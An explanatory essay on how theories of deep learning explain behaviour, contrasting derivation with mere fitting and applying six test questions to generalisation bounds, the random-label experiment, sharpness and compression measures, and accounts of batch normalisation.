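# Explaining versus fitting observed behaviour in theories of deep learning

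## What separates deriving a behaviour from fitting it

Deep learning is a way of building software by training a neural network on examples. An algorithm gradually adjusts the network's millions or billions of numbers until its outputs match the examples well. Image recognition, machine translation and today's chatbots all use it. Engineers found most of the method by trial and error, and theorists are still trying to explain why it works. They want to know why networks do well on data they weren't trained on, why error falls along smooth curves as networks grow, why some abilities appear late and suddenly, and why language models state falsehoods so fluently.

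Explanations of deep learning vary widely in strength. Some theorists start from a description of the training procedure and derive the behaviour by argument, so a different result would have exposed a mistake in the argument or its premises. Others show that the behaviour fits their theory, but not that the opposite behaviour would have fitted it any worse. Both groups say they "explain" the behaviour, often with similar amounts of mathematics. The difference matters most to people who want to use a theory in advance, for example to set up an expensive training run or judge whether the next model will share the last one's faults, because a theory that fits every outcome cannot help them.

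### How training works

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a training set-up by four components. The architecture is a function f(x; θ), a chain of simple operations that turns an input x into an output; θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, the weights. The data are a finite set of examples, often pairs of an input and the desired output. The task takes the form of a loss L(θ), a single number that measures how badly the network does on those examples. Finally there is a learning rule for changing the weights, which start at random values. In its plainest form the rule is gradient descent:

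θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Each step therefore moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets how far. Suppose a network has a single weight θ and the loss (θ − 3)². Starting from θ = 0 with η = 0.1, the gradient is −6, so the first step moves θ to 0.6. The gradient there is −4.8, so the second step moves θ to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Real training updates every weight at once and usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Theorists call the step-by-step path of the weights and outputs the training dynamics.

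A language model follows the same scheme with text as its data. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. For a single token, −log p is about 0.69 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred.

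Engineers reduce the loss on the training examples to get generalisation, which is good performance on data that played no part in training. The training loss alone is a poor guide to generalisation, because a large network can usually fit its training examples with many different settings of the weights, only some of which generalise. Similarly, a straight line and a wildly bending curve can pass through the same three points. A training procedure's tendency to end up at some of these settings and not others is its inductive bias, and much of the theory of deep learning is an attempt to describe it. Theorists often use sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights. Formally, sharpness is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives; in the one-weight example above it is 2 everywhere. When sharpness is high, the slope of the loss changes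 quickly as the weights move in at least one direction.

Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", which makes deep learning unlike most sciences. Astronomers had to infer the law of gravity from observations, but a theorist of deep learning can read the equations that govern training from the program and record every weight, gradient and loss value. Training is still hard to explain because a great many weights interact through nonlinear operations, and the data, such as the text on a large part of the internet, have no simple mathematical description.

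Anyone with enough computers can reproduce a network's behaviour from complete premises by rerunning the training program, but nobody would call the rerun an explanation. A theory has to derive the behaviour in fewer steps, with most of the details left out. Simon and colleagues compare a theory that left nothing out to a map the size of the world. They hope for a body of such theory modelled on physics, which they call learning mechanics, though whether it could ever explain the high-level behaviour of large models became a matter of dispute in 2026.

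### Derivation and its weaker relatives

A derivation is an argument that reaches a behaviour from stated premises about architecture, data, objective and learning rule. Compatibility is a much weaker standard, since it requires only that the theory not rule out the observed behaviour, even though the theory might equally have allowed a different one.

A textbook example of the difference is the apparent backward motion of the planets, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) takes from the philosopher John Worrall. Seen from Earth, the planets sometimes appear to travel backwards across the sky. If Earth and the planets all circle the sun, as Copernicus held, this has to happen, because Earth periodically passes the other planets. It does not follow if everything circles Earth, so Ptolemaic astronomers added epicycles, small circles that ride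 on the large ones, and adjusted them until they matched the observed motion. Choosing between the systems by closeness of fit would have favoured the wrong one, because Ptolemy's many adjustable "knobs" made his model more accurate than Copernicus's first version, as Boaz Barak recalls in Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*.

Derivations also differ in whether the observation came before or after the theory. A retrodiction derives a result that people already knew when they built the theory. The standard example is Einstein's account of the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about but which Einstein, on the usual telling, did not use to construct general relativity. A new prediction states a result that nobody has yet observed. For example, general relativity predicted that starlight would bend by 1.75 arcseconds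 near the sun, and two expeditions went to measure the bending during the eclipse of 1919.

Philosophers call it accommodation when a theorist uses an observation to build or adjust a theory, and since the nineteenth century they have argued over whether accommodation supports a theory less than prediction does. William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a middle position. Data contain noise, and a theorist who has seen all the data may overfit, which means matching the theory to the noise as well as the pattern. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie sees all of it before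 proposing hers. If the two theories are identical, or if a reader can inspect both and score them for overfitting, it makes no difference when each scientist saw the data. But a reader who cannot inspect the theories has some reason to trust Penny's more, because her success with the later data is evidence that she did not overfit the earlier data.

The score comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data, and subtracts k, the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter therefore improves the score only if it raises the log-probability by more than 1. Counting parameters is a doubtful guide to neural networks, because they can fit noisy training data exactly and still generalise. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses that finding, which looks paradoxical only to someone who expects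 simpler models to generalise better. Counting parameters is still sensible for theories about networks, since these tend to have few parameters and few data points.

A sound derivation from premises nobody tuned can still fail to explain a particular case. A how-actually explanation has the form "p because q", while a how-possibly explanation claims only that p could have come about because of q. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, gives the example of the Neanderthals' disappearance. Competition with modern humans might account for it, and so might a changing environment, but only one possible explanation is the actual one, though it may combine several factors. His main case is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Two types of agent live on a grid, each agent moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own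 type, and the grid sorts itself into separate blocks although no agent had a strong preference for that. Verreault-Julien accepts that real cities with such mild preferences have a tendency to segregate. He denies that this explains how actual cities became segregated, since a tendency can exist without taking effect, and other causes such as income or institutional discrimination can produce the same pattern. Much of deep learning theory consists of toy models in this sense, networks or datasets simple enough to solve on paper, so its derivations may likewise show only how a behaviour could arise in real networks.

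Machine-learning papers have often blurred these distinctions. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised "speculation in the guise of *explanations*". Their main example was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors attributed its benefits to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of those signals as training proceeds. They never specified how to measure the change, so the claim was too vague to be true or false, but later authors repeated it as well known. Lipton and Steinhardt also criticised Steinhardt's own earlier claim that high-dimensional data give an attacker more room to fool a model, which he had made without running any experiment that varied the dimension. Their example of good practice was the paper that introduced dropout,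 another training technique. That paper discusses a speculative parallel with sexual reproduction at length, but only in a section headed "Motivation".

A paper can include a theorem that does not explain its results. The paper that introduced Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, included a theorem that the method converges on convex (bowl-shaped) losses, but its main concern was neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, though Adam's strong experimental results had never depended on it. Lipton and Steinhardt also warn that the word "generalisation" covers both success on fresh data of the same kind and success in a new setting. A theorem about the first does not prove anything about the second.

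### Six questions

The following questions turn these distinctions into tests that a reader can put to any theory of training.

1. Which premises come from the training set-up, and which does the theorist assume?
2. Did the theorist fix the theory's numbers without the data to be explained?
3. Did the theory make a new prediction that held?
4. Does an intervention on the supposed cause change the effect as stated?
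5. Do rival theories predict something different?
6. Does the result hold in large models that engineers train in the ordinary way?

Question 1 is about where the conclusion comes from. Simon and colleagues want a theory of learning to proceed from first principles, and they tolerate interim assumptions as long as someone eventually explains them. Some assumptions are fairly harmless. The number of layers in a network, such as ten, is a fact about the program. Inputs that follow a bell curve and infinitely wide layers are idealisations, which an experimenter can check or relax. An assumption about how training turns out, for instance that the network settles on the simplest rule that fits the data, needs more scrutiny because it may already contain most of what the theorist set out to derive.

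The second question concerns free parameters, which are numbers that a theorist sets by fitting the data under discussion. Worrall's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the pattern of light and dark bands that sodium light makes after passing through two slits. A physicist can work out the light's wavelength from the pattern, and the wave theory with that wavelength will then match the pattern. The match supports this version of the theory only if there are independent grounds for believing that light is a wave. Using the same wavelength to predict the result of a one-slit experiment, however, does test the wave theory. Fitting parameters is not wrong in itself. Deborah Mayo points out that a teacher who computes a class's average score has built the claim entirely from the data, and the claim could hardly be better supported. The mistake is to count a match as evidence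 for a theory when its free parameters would have ensured the match anyway.

If Hitchcock and Sober are right, question 3 matters mainly because readers seldom know everything about how a theory came to be. Keynes went further and called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", because he thought what counts is the reasons people had for the theory beforehand. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) even argues that accommodation can have the advantage, since a theorist who openly accommodated the data had less reason to tamper with them. In deep learning, though, the practical argument for new predictions seems strong because small experiments are so quick. A theorist can run one in an afternoon, adjust the theory and write up the two in the opposite order. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, consider a scientist who secretly accommodates the data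 and claims to have predicted them, and they ask why everyone would see this as cheating if prediction carried no extra weight. A retrodiction with nothing adjustable in it still deserves considerable credit.

The idea behind question 4 comes from the philosopher James Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) and later work. As Franklin-Hall (2016) summarises his view in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, causal information explains because it answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An intervention changes the supposed cause, holds the rest as fixed as possible, and looks at the effect. Few sciences can do this as freely as deep learning, where a researcher can repeat a training run with the same data and the same random starting weights and alter one setting. But it is hard to change only one possible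 cause. A higher learning rate, for example, alters both the sharpness of the places where training ends up and how far the weights travel, so if generalisation improves, either might be responsible. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a case in which researchers for years wrongly attributed a series of improvements in language modelling to new architectures. When Melis and colleagues tuned the training settings of all the contenders with equal care, an architecture hardly modified since 1997 performed best.

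Question 5 arises from underdetermination, the situation in which several theories fit the same data. On the traditional view of curve fitting, the data points never determine the form of the curve, so the choice has to rest on simplicity or background theory. Forster and Sober, in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), argued that Akaike's score lets the choice depend more on the data than this view allows. But two theories with equal fit and equally many parameters get the same score. Only an observation on which they disagree can distinguish them, and researchers surprisingly often present a successful fit without asking whether a competing account would have fitted too.

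The last question is the Neanderthal and checkerboard problem again. A toy network may show late, sudden learning for a reason its designers fully understand, while a large language model shows something similar for a different reason. "The ordinary way" means with a standard architecture, the usual learning rule and natural data, rather than a set-up designed to produce the effect. A theory that fails this test has a narrower scope but isn't necessarily wrong. Simon and colleagues expect the theory they hope for to have the opposite limit, holding for realistic networks but failing for many small or handcrafted ones.

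### A worked example

Suppose two theories predict the exponent of the power law by which a network's error falls as its training data grow. Under theory A the exponent lies between 0.4 and 0.6, while under theory B it can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Each theory assigns equal probability to all values in its range. If experimenters then measure an exponent of 0.49, the result is consistent with both theories.

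The evidence nevertheless favours A. Theory A spreads its probability over a range of width 0.2, which gives a density of 1/0.2 = 5 at the observed value. B spreads the same total over a width of 1, which gives a density of 1. If the theories were equally likely beforehand, this ratio of 5 raises the probability of A to 5/6, or about 83 per cent. The narrow range that gives A this advantage also made it easier to refute. A measurement of 0.7 would have ruled out A but not B, and if B were true, there was an 80 per cent chance of a result outside A's range.

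If the measurement is poor, so that a reading of 0.49 means only that the exponent is equally likely to be anywhere within 0.4 of it, the same calculation gives A an advantage of just 1.25. The advantage also shrinks if the measurement is exact but the theory is looser. Suppose the premises fix the width of the predicted range at 0.2 but not its location, and the theorist centred it on 0.5 after seeing the result. If the centre could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the average density at 0.49 is again 1.25, and most of the advantage over B is gone, although the published theory is unchanged. For this reason, Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, objected to the use of close fits as evidence in psychology. They wrote that a good fit doesn't show how much the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those other outcomes, or whether any other outcome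 was likely in the first place. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, likewise concludes that strong support requires a test the theory might plausibly have failed.

The ratio can't separate theories that make the same prediction. Suppose a third theory, C, predicts the same even spread of exponents from 0.4 to 0.6 as A, but from entirely different premises about the data. The ratio between A and C is 1, and a more precise measurement will leave it at 1. To separate them, one would have to find a change to the data or the network for which A and C predict different exponents, then train the network again.

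## Error bounds that hold without explaining generalisation

In the example above, theory B was hard to refute because it allowed any exponent from 0 to 1. Some theories of generalisation are even harder to refute. Statistical learning theory provides proven upper limits on a trained model's error rate on new data. These limits hold whenever their premises do, but for large neural networks many of them are above 100 per cent.

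### How a uniform-convergence bound works

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to a class, such as "cat" or "lorry". Its true error rate is its error rate over all the inputs it could be given. If someone fixes a classifier before seeing any data, its error rate on n random examples will usually be close to its true error rate when n is large, just as the share of heads in many tosses of a fair coin is usually close to one half. This reasoning fails for a trained classifier, because the training algorithm uses the examples to choose the classifier and may choose one that happens to do unusually well on them.

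Theorists get round the problem with uniform convergence, a guarantee that covers every classifier in a class at once. If training error and true error are close for all of them, it doesn't matter which one the algorithm picks. For a class of |H| classifiers the argument takes two steps. For any single classifier, the probability that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of the |H| classifiers is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

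true error ≤ training error + √[(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.022. A classifier that gets 5 per cent of its training examples wrong therefore has a true error of at most 7.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The only assumption about the data is that training and new examples are drawn independently from the same source.

When a class is infinite, theorists replace the count with a measure of capacity, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit data. The best known measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that uniform convergence holds exactly when capacity is finite, and that the guarantee gets stronger as capacity shrinks. Capacity need not follow the number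 of parameters, since the sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a small image network with 1,649,402 weights, trained on 50,000 photographs. At 32 bits per weight, ln |H| is about 36.6 million and the added term is about 19, so the bound on the network's error rate on new photographs is about 1,900 per cent. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because, although true, it would also hold for a network that got every new photograph wrong. Bringing the added term down to 0.1 would take about 1.8 billion photographs, but the real network had an error rate of about 14 per cent after training on 50,000.

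### The random-label experiment

Theorists often defend loose bounds by saying that the constants are pessimistic but the general idea is right. Zhang and colleagues found a way to test that idea. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then trained them again after replacing every training label with a random one. The random labels could not help a network classify a new photograph. The results below come from runs without regularisers, which engineers add to discourage overfitting.

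| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0% | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100.0% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 100.0% | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 100.0% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

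The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, with the same training settings and only a modest increase in training time. On ImageNet, which has about a million training images in a thousand classes, a larger network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on random labels.

A bound that depends only on the model class and the number of examples has the same value whether the Inception network is trained on true or random labels. With random labels, training and test error differ by 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least 0.9 to hold. With true labels, the difference is 14 points, but the bound is still at least 0.9. A better proof can't lower it further, because the two runs differ only in their labels and the bound doesn't take labels into account.

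The part of the class that gradient descent can reach isn't small enough to explain generalisation, because the same algorithm also reached the memorising solutions. Regularisers don't explain it either. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images, the Inception network's test accuracy fell only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent.

None of this contradicts statistical learning theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a class of models needs low capacity to have a guarantee that holds for every possible source of data. A network without that guarantee can still do well on one source, such as photographs.

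### Bounds for the solutions that training finds

After 2016, theorists tried to tighten the bounds by taking the trained weights into account. Many of the new bounds depended on how far the weights had moved from their starting values and on how much each layer could stretch its input. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained a five-layer network on images of handwritten digits and checked how such bounds change with the number of training examples, m. The test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the error by a factor of about 2.7 and raises the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The network updated its weights after every example, and the mismatch was less severe with larger batches. Even so, a theory of generalisation should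 correctly predict whether more data raises or lowers the error in an ordinary training run.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which no uniform-convergence bound can work. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two parts. A few coordinates carry the signal 2y**u**, where **u** is a fixed vector of length 1/√m and m is the number of training examples. The remaining coordinates, which far outnumber the training examples, are random noise with squared length about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights become 2m**u**, and its noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

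The classifier is right about an input when its output multiplied by y is positive. The signal always contributes 4 to this product. On a training example, the example's own noise vector is part of the noise weights and contributes about 32 more, for a total of about 36. The noise in a new example is almost unrelated to the noise weights, so the product stays near 4. The classifier therefore has almost no error on training or new data.

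If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. The noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is exactly as likely a sample as the original. A uniform-convergence bound must hold for all classifiers at once on all but a small fraction of possible samples. The excluded samples must be the same for every classifier, so we can't exclude a different reversed set for each one. The bound must therefore cover a case in which the measured error is 100 per cent and the true error is almost zero. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the bound is nearly 1 even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent finds and that have tiny true error.

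Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in an experiment with a wide two-layer network trained to distinguish points on two spheres of slightly different radius. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified the whole set, though its error on fresh points was small. Both cases are artificial, and they only conjecture that ordinary deep networks are similar, with a decision boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny irregularities near the training points. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation.

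### Measures that correlate with generalisation

A measure can be useless as a numerical bound and still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested this for about 40 measures. They gave each of seven training settings, such as depth, learning rate and batch size, three possible values and trained a network for every combination, making 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. With repeats and another dataset, the total was over 10,000. They stopped each run at the same training loss and checked whether networks with a higher value of the measure also had a larger gap between training and test error.

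They scored the agreement between the two rankings from −1 to 1, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A measure built from the layers' stretching factors scored −0.537, so it put about three pairs of networks out of four in the wrong order. Measures related to sharpness did best. The top one, based on how much the weights can change before the network starts to misclassify its training examples, scored 0.484 and put about three pairs out of four in the right order.

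Part of such a score can be spurious. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that depended only on a network's depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.362. They therefore also computed scores by comparing networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged these scores over the seven settings. The depth-only measure dropped to 0.11 on this test, while the best sharpness measure scored 0.516.

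An average can still conceal complete failures, as Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting, discarded differences too small to distinguish from noise, and looked at each measure's worst result. Across 24 measures and about 1.6 million comparisons, every measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change of setting. The worst case is a harsh standard for so many experiments, and most of the measures did handle changes in the amount of training data well, while a few handled changes in depth over part of the range. But a measure that works only for some settings probably tracks something that usually accompanies good generalisation, not its cause.

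Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. A provable bound on the error of these machines depends on the length of the learned weight vector. Doubling every weight doubles this length and loosens the bound, but the machine still classifies every input the same way. The length therefore can't cause the low error, even if the bound matches the error well in practice.

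Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made a similar objection to sharpness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many networks use rectifier units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. Take a network with one such unit and two positive weights, a and b, and let the loss be (ab − 1)². Wherever ab = 1, the loss is zero and the sharpness is 2(a² + b²). The sharpness is therefore 4 when a = b = 1, but about 200 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. The two networks give the same output for every input, so they generalise equally well.

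The objection rules out sharpness, in its plain form, as a sufficient explanation, but sharpness may still matter among the networks that training usually produces. The best measure in Jiang and colleagues' study scales each change to the size of the weight. This removes the difficulty in the two-weight example, because a 1 per cent change in a or b has the same effect in both versions. There is also reason to expect a connection between flatness and generalisation. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) notes that the weights of a flat solution can be stored less precisely, which makes the network easier to compress.

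### Compression and soft preferences

Wilson thinks theorists have exaggerated the puzzle. In his view, good generalisation requires a large class of models rather than a small one, combined with a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some solutions that doesn't exclude the others. His simplest example is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits a simple curve to points that lie on one, yet it can also fit pure noise exactly. Gaussian processes, an older kind of statistical model, also behave like networks when trained on partly random labels, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to deep learning.

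Wilson also argues that suitable bounds have existed for decades. One replaces ln |H| in the formula above with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the weight that a prior gives to the classifier h. A prior is a set of weights on all the possible classifiers, chosen before seeing the data and adding up to at most 1. If all the weights are equal, the bound is the same as the old one, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out. If short descriptions get more weight, for example 2^−k for a description of k bits, networks that compress well get a better bound. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea from a single network to a distribution of networks.

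If the small Inception network could be compressed to 10,000 bits and still fit all 50,000 training photographs, the bound on its error would fall from 1,900 per cent to about 26 per cent. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten labels takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised random labels will almost never have a shorter description. Its bound is about 107 per cent, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network that gets 90 per cent of new photographs wrong. The compression bound therefore distinguishes the two runs in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which a bound based on the size of the class cannot do.

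Learning theory now provides some informative error bounds for large networks. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who proved that, with 95 per cent confidence, a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6 per cent. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports non-vacuous bounds for language models with up to 70 billion parameters.

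But computing such a bound requires training the network, compressing it and measuring the size of the file, which nobody has derived from the architecture, the data and the learning rule. The theorem therefore shows that a network generalises if training has found a compressible solution that fits the examples, but not why training finds one. Wilson himself calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. One suggestion is that such solutions fill a larger share of the space of possible weights as networks grow, an idea that Bayesian theories of learning develop.

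The theorem holds for any prior fixed in advance, even one that gives short codes to convoluted functions and long codes to straight lines, so it doesn't favour simplicity as such, either. It relies only on the fact that few classifiers can have large weights if the weights add up to at most 1. This helps to reconcile Wilson with Sterkenburg and colleagues, who know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation. They object that recent explanations use the word "simplicity" to make a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

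The no-free-lunch theorem implies that some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Suppose three unseen pictures each show a cat or a dog. There are eight ways to label them, and any set of three guesses gets an average of 1.5 right across the eight. So if all labellings are equally likely, no learning method does better than guessing on data it hasn't seen. Networks generalise because real labellings are not equally likely and the networks' biases happen to suit them. Wilson cites evidence that both neural networks and natural data are biased towards short descriptions. This seems a plausible explanation of why the two match, but a derivation would also have to show how gradient descent produces the networks' bias.

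### The six questions

The bounds assume little (question 1), but the quantity that mostly determines their value, a norm or a compressed size, is measured on the trained network. Nobody fits free parameters to the test error (question 2). The choice of prior and compression scheme leaves some freedom, though the theorem limits it by requiring that the prior not depend on the training examples.

An upper limit is hard to refute by measuring the error, because a limit of 16.6 per cent is compatible with an error of 16 per cent or of 1 per cent. Wilson reports that compression bounds also follow "double descent", in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow. This is a retrodiction rather than a new prediction, because researchers already knew that curve. The norm-based bounds did make a prediction about the effect of more data, but Nagarajan and Kolter found the opposite.

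Interventions (question 4) count against plain norms and sharpness, which can be changed without changing the error. Compression does better, because randomising the labels worsens both the bound and the generalisation. Another intervention is to change the learning rule. Wilson reports that Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found networks with low training loss, and that these networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. This suggests that the particular path of gradient descent isn't necessary for reasonable generalisation. The bounds could not have settled this (question 5), because they are computed in the same way however the network was found. The same bound is therefore compatible with a theory that attributes generalisation to the optimiser and with one that attributes it to the number of good solutions.

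Non-vacuous bounds now exist for larger models, but they still come with conditions. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) described its bounds as "far from tight" and estimated that a sharp one would require compressing a network to about 30 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the size its method achieved. The first non-vacuous bounds for language models applied only to models that wrote poor text, because the required compression altered training so heavily. Later bounds cover better models but still usually require compression or reduced numerical precision, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes. A bound on a compressed network doesn't automatically apply to the original. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier with an excellent bound, but they proved that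 no uniform-convergence argument can extend that bound to the classifier that gradient descent produced.

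## Two popular explanations that failed when tested

Two theories that became popular in the late 2010s proposed causes that researchers could test by altering them, which isn't possible with an error bound because it doesn't identify a cause of generalisation. According to the theory of internal covariate shift, which Lipton and Steinhardt criticised as too vague, batch normalisation works by steadying the inputs to each layer. In the information bottleneck theory, networks generalise because they discard information about their inputs. Both theories fit the results of the first experiments, but experiments that altered the supposed causes gave evidence against them.

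### Batch normalisation and shifting inputs

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) proposed adding an operation to the layers of a network. Each unit in a layer produces one value for every example in a training batch. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of these values and divides by their standard deviation. If a unit gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four examples, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the values become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies these by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β, which lets it restore the original scale if that reduces the loss.

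Ioffe and Szegedy reasoned that the last layer of a network has to keep readjusting because its inputs change as the earlier layers learn. They expected later layers to learn faster if batch normalisation reduced this shift by fixing the mean and variance of their inputs. They also worried that a shift could push sigmoid units into the range of large inputs, where their output is nearly flat and their gradient almost vanishes.

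On images of handwritten digits, the inputs to a typical unit were much steadier during training with batch normalisation, and the network learned faster. On ImageNet, the original network took 31.0 million steps to reach 72.2 per cent accuracy, and the same network with batch normalisation took 13.3 million. A version with a learning rate five times higher and several other changes took 2.1 million. Without batch normalisation, the higher learning rate made the weights grow until the computer could no longer represent them.

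This explanation does well on question 3, because reasoning about shifting inputs led to a new technique that worked. The technique also worked in a large network (question 6). But Ioffe and Szegedy never changed the shift alone (question 4), and batch normalisation has other effects. For example, multiplying all the weights of a normalised layer by 10 leaves its output the same and makes the gradient for those weights ten times smaller, which slows the growth of large weights. Ioffe and Szegedy pointed this out but didn't test whether this effect alone could explain the faster training (question 5). A year later, *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited them with having "identified an important problem" and offered another technique for removing it.

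Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, reintroduced the shifts while training an image network on CIFAR-10. After each normalisation, they randomly scaled and shifted the values, using a different noise distribution at every step. A unit's average shift could be up to half a standard deviation in either direction. If batch normalisation worked by keeping inputs steady, this noise should have removed most of its advantage.

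The network with noisy batch normalisation trained nearly as fast as one with ordinary batch normalisation and much faster than one without, although its layer inputs were less steady than those of either. The same noise stopped the network without batch normalisation from training at all. Shifts in layer inputs can therefore do harm, but batch normalisation doesn't have to prevent them to speed up training.

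The mean and variance could be the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition closer to the original concern: how much a layer's gradient changes once the earlier layers have made their updates. In a 25-layer linear network without batch normalisation, the gradient hardly changed. Batch normalisation was supposed to reduce this shift, but adding it made the gradients before and after the updates almost uncorrelated, even though the network trained far better.

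### The smoother-loss account

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. A training step may overshoot if the gradient changes a lot along the way, so a steady gradient makes large steps safe. Early in training, they found that the gradient changed nearly 100 times less along its own direction with batch normalisation than without it.

They also proved a theorem about adding batch normalisation after one layer. Let G be the length of the loss's gradient with respect to that layer's outputs, and let σ be the standard deviation of a unit's outputs over the batch. Then

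G² with normalisation ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (G² without normalisation − two terms that are never negative)

When γ equals σ, the normalised loss is never steeper than the unnormalised loss. When γ is larger than σ, the theorem allows it to be steeper, so Santurkar and colleagues relied on their observation that σ tends to be large in practice. The theorem also compares two networks with identical weights, although their weights soon differ once training begins.

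*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) examined the points that training reaches. The experiment used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, all of them at each step, and the same learning rates with and without batch normalisation. In both networks, the measure of smoothness that Santurkar and colleagues used settled at 2/η, which depends only on the learning rate η. The network with batch normalisation still trained faster at every learning rate, so greater smoothness along the path can't be the reason.

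Santurkar and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this finding. At their learning rate of 0.1, the measure hovered around 20, or 2/0.1, in both networks. They had found a large difference in the deep linear network, but only by measuring the gradient over distances up to 30 times the length of the actual step. At the actual step length, the difference disappeared. The 2021 paper says that smoothness over longer distances may still explain why batch normalisation permits larger learning rates. This part of the account seems the most likely to survive, though the new experiments used small networks and mostly avoided random batches.

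Batch normalization has several rival explanations. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that it helps by separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each more or less independently. Papers cited in *Batch Normalization Decomposed* (2024) credit it with tuning the learning rate automatically, or with preventing the signals in deep random networks from collapsing into a few directions.

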